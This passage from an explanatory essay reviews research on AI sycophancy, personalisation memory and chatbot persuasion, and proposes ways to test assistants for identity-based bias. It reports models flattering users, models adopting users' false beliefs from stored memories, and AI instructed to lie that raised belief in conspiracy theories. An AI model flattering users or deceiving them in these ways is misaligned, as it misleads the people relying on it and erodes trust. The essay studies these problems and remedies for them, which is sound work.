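Two choices make this gap look larger. The human rate for the Reddit disputes was zero because the researchers selected only posts in which the forum blamed the poster. The rates for general advice also leave out answers that neither explicitly endorsed nor explicitly rejected the user's action, which were the majority for every model and for the humans. The preprint's figures imply that, across all answers, humans explicitly endorsed the user 12% of the time and the models between 11% and 40%. Most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but most requests for advice did not receive an explicit endorsement.

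### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could affect the results.

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Cheng and colleagues (own conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison for the agreeable assistant | No conversation | An assistant that condemns the user |
| Main outcome | A choice | Belief in being right and willingness to make amends |
| What the person has at stake | Usually a few dollars | Self-image and a relationship |
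| Instruction to agree | None, or to build the user's confidence | To treat the user's actions as justified |

The comparison alone could explain the disagreement. In the experiment on people's own conflicts, people's belief that they were right averaged about 4.2 after they talked to the condemning assistant and 5.2 after the approving one. If people who talked to nobody would have averaged 5.5, then both assistants made people less sure they were right, the approving one slightly and the condemning one much more. If they would have averaged 4.2, approval caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues had no group that could show which case is true. They explain that a neutral assistant is hard to design because people often took neutral replies as approval, but a group with no conversation would have avoided that problem.

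When the comparisons are similar, both studies found that a more agreeable assistant leaves people closer to where they started, or surer of it, than a less agreeable one does. Conlon and Schwardmann's more agreeable assistant left choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their baseline assistant did. Only their study shows whether people would have been better off without the conversation, and for the tasks it tested, they mostly would not have been.

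The type of outcome may also matter. In the decision tasks, people felt surer of their choices with the more agreeable assistant but did not change them. Belief in being right is more like that confidence than like a choice about money. But the type of outcome cannot explain everything, because approval also affected whether people apologised in writing.

Making the assistant more agreeable reduced its benefit in the decision tasks, so a stronger instruction might have pushed choices apart. The more agreeable assistant in those tasks still drew 23% of its considerations from the other side, whereas Cheng and colleagues told theirs what verdict to reach. They argue that their approving assistant was realistic, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when given the same conversations. However, those conversations included the experimental assistant's earlier replies, which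 may have made the models more likely to endorse users too.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more agreeable assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared some agreement with more agreement, while Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation. People may dislike being told they are wrong without wanting extra praise. Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation, as does the modest preference for agreement in the rating data.

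Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models to see whether assistants on the market are becoming more flattering. All 54 favoured the user's side, about two-thirds of them less strongly than the baseline assistant did. They found no clear rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

The difference that matters most for identity-protective belief is what people have at stake, and it is also the hardest to assess. Neither study varied the stake while keeping the assistant and the comparison the same. If protecting self-image were the main cause, approval should have had its largest effect when people discussed their own conflicts. Its effect there was the smallest, about half as large as in the first experiment with imagined disputes. People know more about their own conflicts and have usually made up their minds already, so if they were learning in the ordinary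 way, they would respond less to new advice. The formats also differed, so the smaller effect does not rule out a role for self-image.

The moral tasks give another reason for caution about self-interest. In most of them, the higher choice was the more generous, honest or cooperative one. The more agreeable assistant moved people who already leaned towards that choice 0.14 standard deviations further towards it, but it did not make people who leaned the other way detectably more selfish. Agreement therefore does not always make people behave worse towards others, although giving away part of $3 is much easier than admitting fault to a sister.

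An assistant is also less able to correct someone in a personal dispute than in a financial decision. It can calculate the return on a savings account, but it has only one side's account of a quarrel and cannot supply what the user has left out. Questions about gun laws fall between the two, because the assistant can draw on research but can select which studies to mention in a brief answer.

Both studies tested only short conversations. Penn State researcher Dana Calacci, quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. An assistant that moderates Carl at first could later stop doing so if, over months of use, a larger share of the considerations it raises favors his side and the opposing ones become familiar.

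## Ways of presenting evidence that do not provoke defensiveness

Showing Carl studies he hasn't seen will help only if he reads them fairly. He may misread an unwelcome study because the numbers are hard to follow, or dismiss it because accepting it would feel like siding with Nora. Researchers have tried to make evidence easier to read and less threatening.

### Help with the reasoning

Yu and Opfer tested a visual aid with 1,000 participants. Some saw the usual table of counts from the gun or skin-cream study, while others saw the same counts on two lines of equal length. For the gun study, one line represented cities with a ban and the other represented cities without one. Green marked the cities where crime fell, and red marked those where it rose. Readers could compare the shares by eye, without calculating percentages.

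With the lines, 56% of people read the data correctly, compared with 43% with the table. That gain of 13 percentage points raised accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above it. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 75% greater accuracy, but that figure refers to the odds of a right answer.

Yu and Opfer expected the lines to help most on gun control, where political bias could interfere, but the lines helped about as much with the skin cream. They therefore seem to make the comparison easier without making people less biased. That is still useful, since Nora and Carl would at least agree on what a study found if both read it correctly.

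Everyone then saw the same data in the other format. People who had started with the lines read the table correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43% for those who started with the table. The group that started with the lines may have learned something about comparing shares, or just remembered their earlier answer. Yu and Opfer did not retest anyone later.

Another approach is to make people consider rival interpretations before they answer. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman had 76 university students read results from invented studies. Before answering, half had to choose the interpretation that best explained the data. When the data were in a table, the choices included two misleading shortcuts and the correct comparison of proportions.

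| | Accuracy without the interpretations | Accuracy with them | Bias without them | Bias with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate students | 43% | 68% | 25 points | 3 points |
| Less numerate students | 28% | 13% | 26 points | 11 points |

Bias here means the difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results. It fell in both groups, but the less numerate students also became less accurate. A group that gets nearly everything wrong can show little bias, so the drop in theirs is not an improvement. Two of the three interpretations of a table supported the wrong answer, and students who could not tell which one was sound may have found a plausible justification for their mistake. An assistant that lists competing readings without explaining which one is sound could give its users the same kind of justification. The study was also small and nearly all the students were liberal,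 so it is weak evidence of how Carl would respond.

Connor and colleagues had 746 participants, mostly British, spend about ten minutes looking into medical research or immigration policy before they saw a table. Half used whatever online sources they liked, and half used rbutr, a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. The two groups read the table about equally well, and only 43% of all participants interpreted it correctly.

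This result doesn't show whether the research helped, because every participant did some. Several also had trouble with the rbutr website. They researched a general topic, whereas Ballarini and Sloman's students weighed interpretations of the data in front of them. Carl may likewise gain more from help with a particular study than from being told to read both sides.

### Making disagreement feel safer

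People may reject evidence they understand if it threatens their view of themselves. In a *self-affirmation* exercise, they first write about something they value, such as their family. This is meant to make them feel secure, so that admitting a mistake is easier. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele tested this in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000). Participants who had affirmed a value were more persuaded by evidence against their view of capital punishment than participants who had not.

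Later political experiments on self-affirmation have been less encouraging. *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (2019), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, compared self-affirmation with graphs of the relevant facts. Across three experiments, the graphs reduced false beliefs, but self-affirmation did not do so consistently. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Benjamin Lyons and others, brought together studies by separate research teams, which found that self-affirmation had little effect on political attitudes or factual beliefs.

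Connor and colleagues also doubt self-affirmation, but for a weaker reason. They trace it to research on stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a stereotype, which they note has replicated poorly. We can infer little from this about whether affirmation helps people accept unwelcome facts. They are more hopeful about encouraging people to take pride in being accurate, so that careless reasoning would threaten their identity, but they did not test this.

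An assistant can also try to disagree more gently. *Conversational receptiveness* means using language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view, for example by acknowledging the other person's point, hedging one's own claims and noting areas of agreement. An assistant might tell Carl that self-defence is a reasonable concern and that some studies support him, then explain why it finds other studies more convincing. This is not sycophancy as long as the assistant still states its disagreement.

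Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and others studied receptive language in *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020). Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, although the more receptive editors may also have differed in other ways. In an experiment, readers rated writers who followed a short guide to receptive language as more desirable future partners and their messages as more persuasive. Those ratings don't show that readers' factual beliefs became more accurate, so the evidence is stronger that receptive language keeps disagreements civil than that it corrects mistakes.

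### Messengers from the same side

Carl might listen more readily to a fellow Republican. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that people could become more willing to reject a rumour, whatever their politics, when the rebuttal came from an unlikely source, such as a Republican disputing a rumour that damaged a Democratic reform. But people may simply find such speakers more credible, so this doesn't prove that the messenger made the facts less threatening.

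In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Americans each discussed an issue of their choice with an AI chatbot. People whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed with them did not detectably change their position. Compared with people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, they felt about 2 points less warmly towards their party on a 100-point scale and thought its members' views were further from their own.

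When the researchers contacted participants again at least four weeks later, the effects on feelings towards the parties had disappeared, but people who had talked to the disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw more distance between themselves and the party's members. So a Republican-sounding assistant might make Carl feel more distant from his party without changing his mind about gun laws. It would also be pretending to belong to a group, and he could lose trust in it if he felt deceived.

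### Curiosity

Some people seem to enjoy finding out that they were wrong. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), Kahan, Asheley Landrum and others measured how much participants seek out and enjoy science for its own sake, then had them choose between two news stories about climate change. One story supported concern about warming and the other challenged it, and the researchers varied which headline promised surprising evidence. More curious participants tended to choose the surprising story even when it went against their politics.

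This is one of the few results about what people choose to read rather than what they believe afterwards. It suggests introducing an unwelcome study as a puzzle, for instance by asking why two careful studies of the same gun law reached opposite conclusions. But the researchers randomised only the headlines and not people's curiosity, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant can make an incurious person curious. A study's being surprising also doesn't necessarily make it good.

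### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Corrections can work without any special technique, and the backfire effect has mostly failed to replicate. How well corrections work on scientific claims is disputed. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) challenged a meta-analysis of 75 studies that found no reliable benefit on average. The meta-analysts' response, *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), defends combining two kinds of comparison. The choice of comparison matters because a correction can leave people believing a false claim less than if nobody had corrected it, but more than if they had never heard it.

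AI models can go further than a standard correction by answering a person's own reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

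In the original results, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. When contacted again after ten days and two months, people from the first experiment showed no significant return towards their earlier beliefs. Belief also fell among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, though by only about 6 points more than in the control group.

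In 2026 *Science* issued a warning about the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants, and that an error in their code had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 people, in which belief still fell by about 20% on average and the fall lasted two months. Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures from 2024 are therefore less reliable than the general finding.

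### Whether facts or manner do the work

This success might occur because people trust a machine to be neutral, feel understood by it, or give in after several rounds of argument. *Just the Facts* tested these explanations by changing parts of the conversation in two experiments with 2,193 people. The table shows results from one experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, out of 100 |
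|---|---|
| Original approach | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. In that version, the AI still called the theory false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. When the AI was told only to inform, it made much less effort to build rapport but changed beliefs about as much as the original did. In the other experiment, which used a newer model, a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic.

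Evidence therefore seems to matter far more than warmth. However, each comparison in the table could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so warmth might still have a small effect. The experiment also doesn't show that an assistant can be rude without doing harm, because the "debate" was only a label given to participants and nobody told the AI to be hostile.

Asking people to reflect on a belief might itself weaken it. An article reposted by Brewminate reports that people softened their conspiracy beliefs after reflecting on them, with or without a chatbot. *Just the Facts* partly checked this by having some participants rate their belief before they explained their evidence. If explaining had weakened the belief, their ratings should have fallen more, but they fell by about the same amount (10.3 points).

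Trust in machines doesn't explain the effect well either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 955 people that such conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with little trust in it still changed theirs by about 11 points more than the control group.

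### Claims that matter to a group

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. They chose a belief tied to party because other conspiracy theories, such as those about faked moon landings, may have little to do with it. One AI tailored its facts to the person's claim, and another also tailored its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and the strongest believers changed the most. The difference between the two AIs was not significant.

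This is good evidence that partisans can accept unwelcome facts from an assistant, at least right after a conversation. It also casts doubt on the idea that an assistant must appeal to Carl's values before he will listen. But the election claims were about particular events that investigators could check, and the assistant would have less decisive evidence on gun laws and homicide.

*Just the Facts* also asked participants whether people close to them shared their theory. Even the quarter with the most support from friends and family lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than similar people in the control group. The average effect was larger, at about 13 points, so social ties may make correction harder, as identity-protective cognition would predict. However, the overall link between social support and resistance could be due to chance.

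Factual conversations can also weaken false beliefs tied to prejudice, as Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, describes the effect as lasting and says that participants also became more favourable towards Jews.

Responding quickly may help when a claim is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026) writes in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that this line of research has shown chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched.

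Changes in feelings seem to fade faster than changes in belief. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with either a chatbot that explained Republican views on the environment or one that discussed cats and dogs. Only about a fifth of the extra warmth towards Republicans remained after a week. A specific reason to doubt a theory may last longer because it still applies whenever the theory comes up, while the memory of a pleasant conversation fades. But the studies of feelings and belief differed in many ways and did not test that explanation.

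People who already doubt a fact may also doubt the assistant that states it. In Wang's *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (2026), Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change. Those who accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible than others did. The study did not randomly assign people's views on climate, so it can't separate the effect of identity from that of prior belief. But it suggests that an assistant that checks facts for anyone who asks will most easily convince people who already accept those facts.

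### Persuasion that makes people less accurate

Evidence changes minds, but people can't always tell whether the evidence is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several models, the AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective.

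Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, and they trusted AI more after talking to it. Tuning an AI on these ratings would have rewarded misleading people. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. A later correction could also reverse the effect, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

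In ordinary political persuasion, methods that make models more convincing can also make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%, by getting the models to use more information. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods reduced accuracy.

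Participants respond to specific, relevant claims that sound like good evidence, whether or not those claims are true. An assistant tuned to win arguments may therefore learn to make more claims than it can support.

### Persuasion, accuracy and the search for evidence

Changing Carl's mind is different from making him more accurate, and neither necessarily makes him look for more evidence. Suppose the best research justifies 50% confidence that concealed-carry laws reduce homicide, and Carl is 70% confident. An assistant that argues him down to 20% has changed his mind but left him less accurate. If it brings him to 50%, he is more accurate, though he may just have taken its word for it. An assistant might instead lead him to compare two opposing studies, in which case he would have examined more evidence but could still be 70% confident that evening.

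Most of the conspiracy experiments measured how much belief fell. When a theory is false, a fall in belief is a gain in accuracy, but researchers who ask only about false claims can't distinguish a better-informed person from one who has become suspicious of everything. In the 2024 experiments, belief also fell by about 3 points for theories that nobody had discussed. People may have learned to judge such theories better, or they may have become more doubtful in general. Asking about true claims as well, as Luettgau and colleagues did in their study of political knowledge, helps distinguish these two explanations.

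More searching doesn't guarantee more accuracy either. Connor and colleagues' participants spent ten minutes looking for information and still read the table badly. A person can also search only for evidence that supports their view. Carl, for example, might ask his assistant for ten more studies that agree with him.

A friendly manner may make people less likely to check what an assistant tells them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the information helped restore some scepticism. An assistant that makes unwelcome facts easier to accept through charm alone will also make its own errors easier to accept.

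Too much suspicion of AI can also keep people from considering opposing evidence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings that the AI was politically biased made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. The strongest warning reduced this willingness by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. People who expect an AI to steer them may give up a useful source of opposing evidence. Naveed and Fain's participants gave their accuracy-first assistant lower ratings, which suggests another reason people might avoid such an assistant.

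### Whether correcting users is manipulation

Carl might reasonably object that nobody asked the assistant to change his mind. A company would be using one model to influence millions of people, many of whom don't share its politics. In the 2024 experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade people "very effectively", but the researchers introduced it to participants as neutral. A developer could use the same method to spread its own opinions and call them corrections.

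Chatbots can steer people towards partisan positions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots that seemed neutral could shift people's preferences for the US budget by framing the issue around values such as fiscal conservatism. It also describes an experiment by Fisher and others in which biased models changed people's views even when those people recognised the bias. An assistant may therefore sway Carl even if he knows it leans one way.

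The best reply is that giving someone reasons they can examine is not manipulation if the assistant is open about what it is doing, since manipulation usually depends on hiding a purpose or getting around a person's judgment. In *Just the Facts*, the conversations worked about as well when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. They also worked when the AI was instructed only to inform, so a developer doesn't need to tell an assistant to persuade anyone. Carl remains free to reject its reasons, and most believers in the experiments still thought their theory was more likely true than false after the conversation.

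An assistant also influences what Carl believes when it lets a false claim pass or lists only the studies that support it. He has even less chance to object to that influence, because he never sees what the assistant left out.

This reply depends on the assistant being accurate and fair. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims checked from the 2024 conversations as true and 0.8% as misleading, and found no liberal or conservative bias. That is reassuring about those conversations, but the assistant could still have presented a slanted selection of true facts.

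The reply is also stronger for some claims than others. If Carl says that humans are not warming the climate, an assistant can correct him because the evidence settles the question. If he says that concealed-carry laws reduce homicide, it can correct a misquoted study, describe the findings he left out and explain why researchers disagree. But pressing him to accept either answer as settled would be steering, however polite.

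## How to build and test an assistant for evidence-seeking

An assistant should be as accurate and fair with Carl as it is with Nora. A developer can test this before release by asking it questions that have right answers and changing only what the assistant is told about the person asking.

### The same question with three profiles

In the basic test, the assistant answers the same factual question three times: with no user profile, with the profile of someone whose side the correct answer favors, and with the profile of someone whose side it threatens. Invented study results like those Kahan used work well because swapping the column headings creates two equally hard versions, one with a correct answer that favors Nora's side and one with a correct answer that favors Carl's.

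The tester should try each version with each profile and pool the results. Otherwise a model that always favours gun control might seem to be flattering Nora. Pooling cancels out this lean, because the lean helps the model answer correctly as much when the truth threatens Carl as when it suits Nora. The test also needs settled questions that a model answers from its training, such as whether humans are warming the climate, with a balance of facts awkward for each party.

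Suppose that an assistant gets these results, which are invented:

| Profile | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Truth suits the user's side | 88% |
| Truth threatens the user's side | 80% |

The identity gap is 8 percentage points. The average score with a profile, 84%, doesn't show this gap, because an assistant that scored 84% with both kinds of profile would have the same average and no gap. A developer who looked only at the average would see a fall of 6 points and might conclude that profiles distract the model a little. Scores of 96% and 84% would average 90%, the same as the score without a profile, so the developer would see no fall despite a 12-point gap.

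The test has to be fairly large. With 100 separate questions for each kind of profile, the margin of error on the 8-point gap would be about 10 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3. Using the same questions for both profiles usually narrows the margin further.

The tester should score the fact, the evidence, the stated confidence and the tone separately. Only the tone should differ between the answers given to Nora and Carl. To score the evidence, the tester can list the relevant findings in advance and record which ones each answer includes. To score confidence, readers who have not seen the profile can estimate how likely the claim sounds from the answer.

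Kelley and Riedl similarly distinguished "affective alignment" (tone and rapport) from "epistemic alignment" (beliefs and resistance to influence). When their AI judge compared two answers, they randomised the order and kept the lengths similar, because such judges tend to favour the first answer and longer answers.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, offers a way to avoid penalising sympathy. Its judge picks out sentences that the user could send or act on, and checks whether any of them overstates the conversation's support for the user's preferred view of what caused something or who deserves blame or praise. If Carl wants help with a letter to a newspaper, the assistant can tell him that it understands his worry about his family's safety. It would fail if it wrote in the letter that research proves the ban caused a rise in crime, when the conversation had mentioned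 only one disputed study.

Users may also misremember what they told the assistant. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions built on plausible but false memories, to test whether a model rejects or accepts them. In a political version, Carl might refer to a study he thinks he shared last month but never did.

### Contradicting people who are right

An assistant that contradicts every claim would get a perfect score on a test that counts only needless agreement. Given 100 true claims and 100 false ones, it would be wrong about all 100 true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, inappropriate pushback.

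A developer should measure this error for each profile too. An assistant trained not to flatter might dispute Carl's claims about guns more readily because of his party. It would then contradict him even when he was right, giving him good reason to stop trusting it.

A user's beliefs can also help a model answer correctly. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested models on questions about science, medicine and morals after invented users had discussed the topics in an earlier chat. When a stored memory contained the user's correct belief, models that had been wrong without it switched to the right answer in 38–43% of science cases and 72–87% of moral ones. An assistant that ignored everything its users believed would lose these corrections. But the models may not have checked whether the user was right, since the same tendency to follow a memory also leads them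 to adopt false beliefs.

### What to measure in people

Testing the answers shows whether an assistant tailors them, but only a trial with people can show whether a better design helps. Such a trial could randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to the old assistant, the new one or no conversation, and measure five outcomes:

- **Accuracy:** people judge true and false claims, some welcome to their side and some unwelcome. On a disputed question such as concealed carry, they can say what particular studies found and how far researchers agree.
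- **Search:** the researchers record which sources people open, how long they spend on them, and whether any challenge their view.
- **Calibration:** people's confidence should match how often they are right. Of the claims they call 70% likely, about 70% should be true.
- **Felt respect:** people say whether the assistant treated them as a reasonable person. This needs its own question, because someone can feel respected and still dislike the answer.
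- **Lasting belief:** the researchers ask about the same claims again several weeks later.

Researchers can score stated probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If Carl is 90% sure of a false claim, he scores 0.81. If the conversation lowers his confidence to 60%, his score improves to 0.36, even though he still thinks the claim is probably true. The score reflects both accuracy and calibration, and people get the best expected score by reporting what they think.

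The outcomes can conflict. People who take the assistant's word may become more accurate but open fewer sources. That might be acceptable for a question about a train timetable, but they may not notice when the assistant is wrong about a gun law. A developer who trained the assistant on felt respect would be tuning it for approval again. It is safer to use felt respect as a check that a more accurate assistant isn't driving people away.

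### Keeping profiles out of the facts

Because a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for factual correction. They did not test either remedy.

In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a method that lets a memory affect an answer's style but not its conclusion. In one example, the assistant knows that the user is a cardiologist, so it can use technical language to explain a new guideline. But if the user prefers treatment A and the patient's results favour treatment B, the user's profession is no reason to recommend A.

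Deleting false or irrelevant memories would not solve this problem. When Ning and colleagues gave a model only accurate memories that were relevant to the task, its accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 75 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The method has three steps. The model first generates hypothetical tasks in which a memory might come up, and works out what the memory could and could not justify in each. It then writes an instruction for using the memory in the current task. Finally, it drafts the answer along with a private record of what supports each part, and checks that the answer uses each memory only as its instruction allows.

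This greatly reduced the failure rate on the sycophancy questions in *PersistBench*, from 77–82% to 51–59% depending on the memory system, but the model still failed more than half the time. A filter that admitted only memories suited to the request made little difference, probably because a memory can be relevant to a question without being evidence about the answer. The method can also make a model worse at using memories when it should. With GPT-5.6-sol, personalisation became 4 to 9 points less accurate on three of the five memory systems and improved slightly on the other two.

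How a system creates memories also matters. Bensal and colleagues found that some memory systems stored the user's mistaken belief but dropped the assistant's correction. They measured how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, it switched 5.7% of the time when it was given the whole earlier chat and 41.2% of the time when it was given memories from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%.

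They then tried three changes to Mem0:

| Change | Moral questions: adopted the user's error | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's replies when extracting memories | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and did not reduce recall. But it had no way to update old information, so it might work less well as months of conversations accumulated. Including the assistant's replies often led the system to record the assistant's correction as part of the user's own beliefs. A better memory would record that Carl made a claim about concealed carry and that the assistant cited a study against it. It should also record any change of mind. When the invented users accepted the assistant's correction, the rate on moral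 questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

In a simpler design, the assistant would draft the factual answer without the profile, then use the profile only to adjust the wording. The three-profile test could show whether adjusting the wording had altered the facts. The assistant could still respond to political cues in Carl's question.

### Changing the training

A developer can also rewrite the rubrics that AI judges use so that they reward kind wording but not agreement. This would probably help only a little, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics that played down values such as kindness lowered inappropriate agreement by only about 1 percentage point. The rubric that played down empathy did not lower it at all, so making an assistant colder may not make it more willing to correct people.

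Another option is to rebalance the ratings so that training does not reward agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend grouping ratings by whether the user was right and how open the user seemed to disagreement, then giving some groups more weight. They also recommend more representative raters, though the benefit of these changes is still only predicted.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* gives a reason to expect limited results from changing only how a model is trained on people's preferences. Before this preference training, developers usually teach the model to imitate written examples of good answers. In three small open models, sycophancy after this earlier stage was already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Developers may therefore need to remove sycophancy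 from the written examples too.

The test closest to Carl's situation provides the weakest support for this conclusion. In that test, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research.

| Share of answers that matched the user's view | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
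| SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training accounted for most of the later rise in opinion-echoing in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, most of the later rise came during a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify. Rewarding correct answers to some questions evidently does not stop a model from echoing opinions on others, so developers should repeat the test after every training stage.

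Training can also target sycophancy directly. Bensal and colleagues cite work by Wei and others on choosing suitable training data, and by Chen and others on adjusting only certain attention heads, which are small components of the network. To address identity, a developer could pair every true and false claim with both Nora's profile and Carl's. Party would then give no clue to the right answer, so a model would earn no extra reward by following the profile. The final test would need topics not used in training, because a model might learn to handle gun laws and climate change without changing how it handles immigration.

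### Opposing evidence and what would change a person's mind

An assistant could show every user the strongest evidence against the view they have expressed. To avoid tailoring the evidence to the user, it could first list the best evidence on each side without seeing the user's profile, then use the same list for Nora and Carl. Carl would get a fair account of the studies linking concealed carry to more crime, and Nora of the studies that found otherwise.

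Experiments with people support part of this design. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots offering unwelcome facts moderated political attitudes. The conversations about conspiracy theories also worked mainly through evidence. But those assistants usually argued against the user, so the results don't show how much people would learn from an answer that presented both sides, or whether they would open the opposing studies.

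The strongest evidence against a user's belief may still be weak. If Nora says that humans are warming the climate, an assistant that gives the contrary case equal space will mislead her. The assistant should say how strong each side's evidence is, and testers should mark it down for exaggerating a disagreement as well as for hiding one.

An assistant could also ask people what would change their minds before it shows them the evidence. Kahan's participants seemed to recheck a table when they disliked what it appeared to show. If Carl has already said that he would trust a comparison of crime rates in cities with and without a ban, he will find it harder to reject that comparison because he dislikes the result. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Carl might name a standard that no study could meet, or find the question patronising. Researchers could test the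 idea by asking some people before they see the evidence, others afterwards and others not at all, then comparing the groups' accuracy and the sources they open.

The designs rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Limit what profiles can affect | Benchmarks only |
| Rewrite judge rubrics | One small model on a benchmark |
| Rebalance preference data | Audits of ratings, without retraining a model |
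| Train directly against sycophancy | Benchmarks only |
| Instruct the assistant to put accuracy first | Benchmarks and Naveed and Fain's trial with 200 people |
| Show strong opposing evidence | Trials with people, mostly of one-sided arguments |
| Ask what would change the user's mind | Indirect evidence only |

### What AI companies promise and measure

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars personalisation in ChatGPT from overriding any principle ranked above a "guideline". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version, where "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view" were both user-level rules, which ranked above guidelines. If both still rank above guidelines, a stored profile should not change what ChatGPT tells Carl about the evidence on guns. He could still ask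 for a one-sided argument, because users can override user-level rules, but his party membership does not count as such a request.

OpenAI also measures whether its models follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. An AI grader scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

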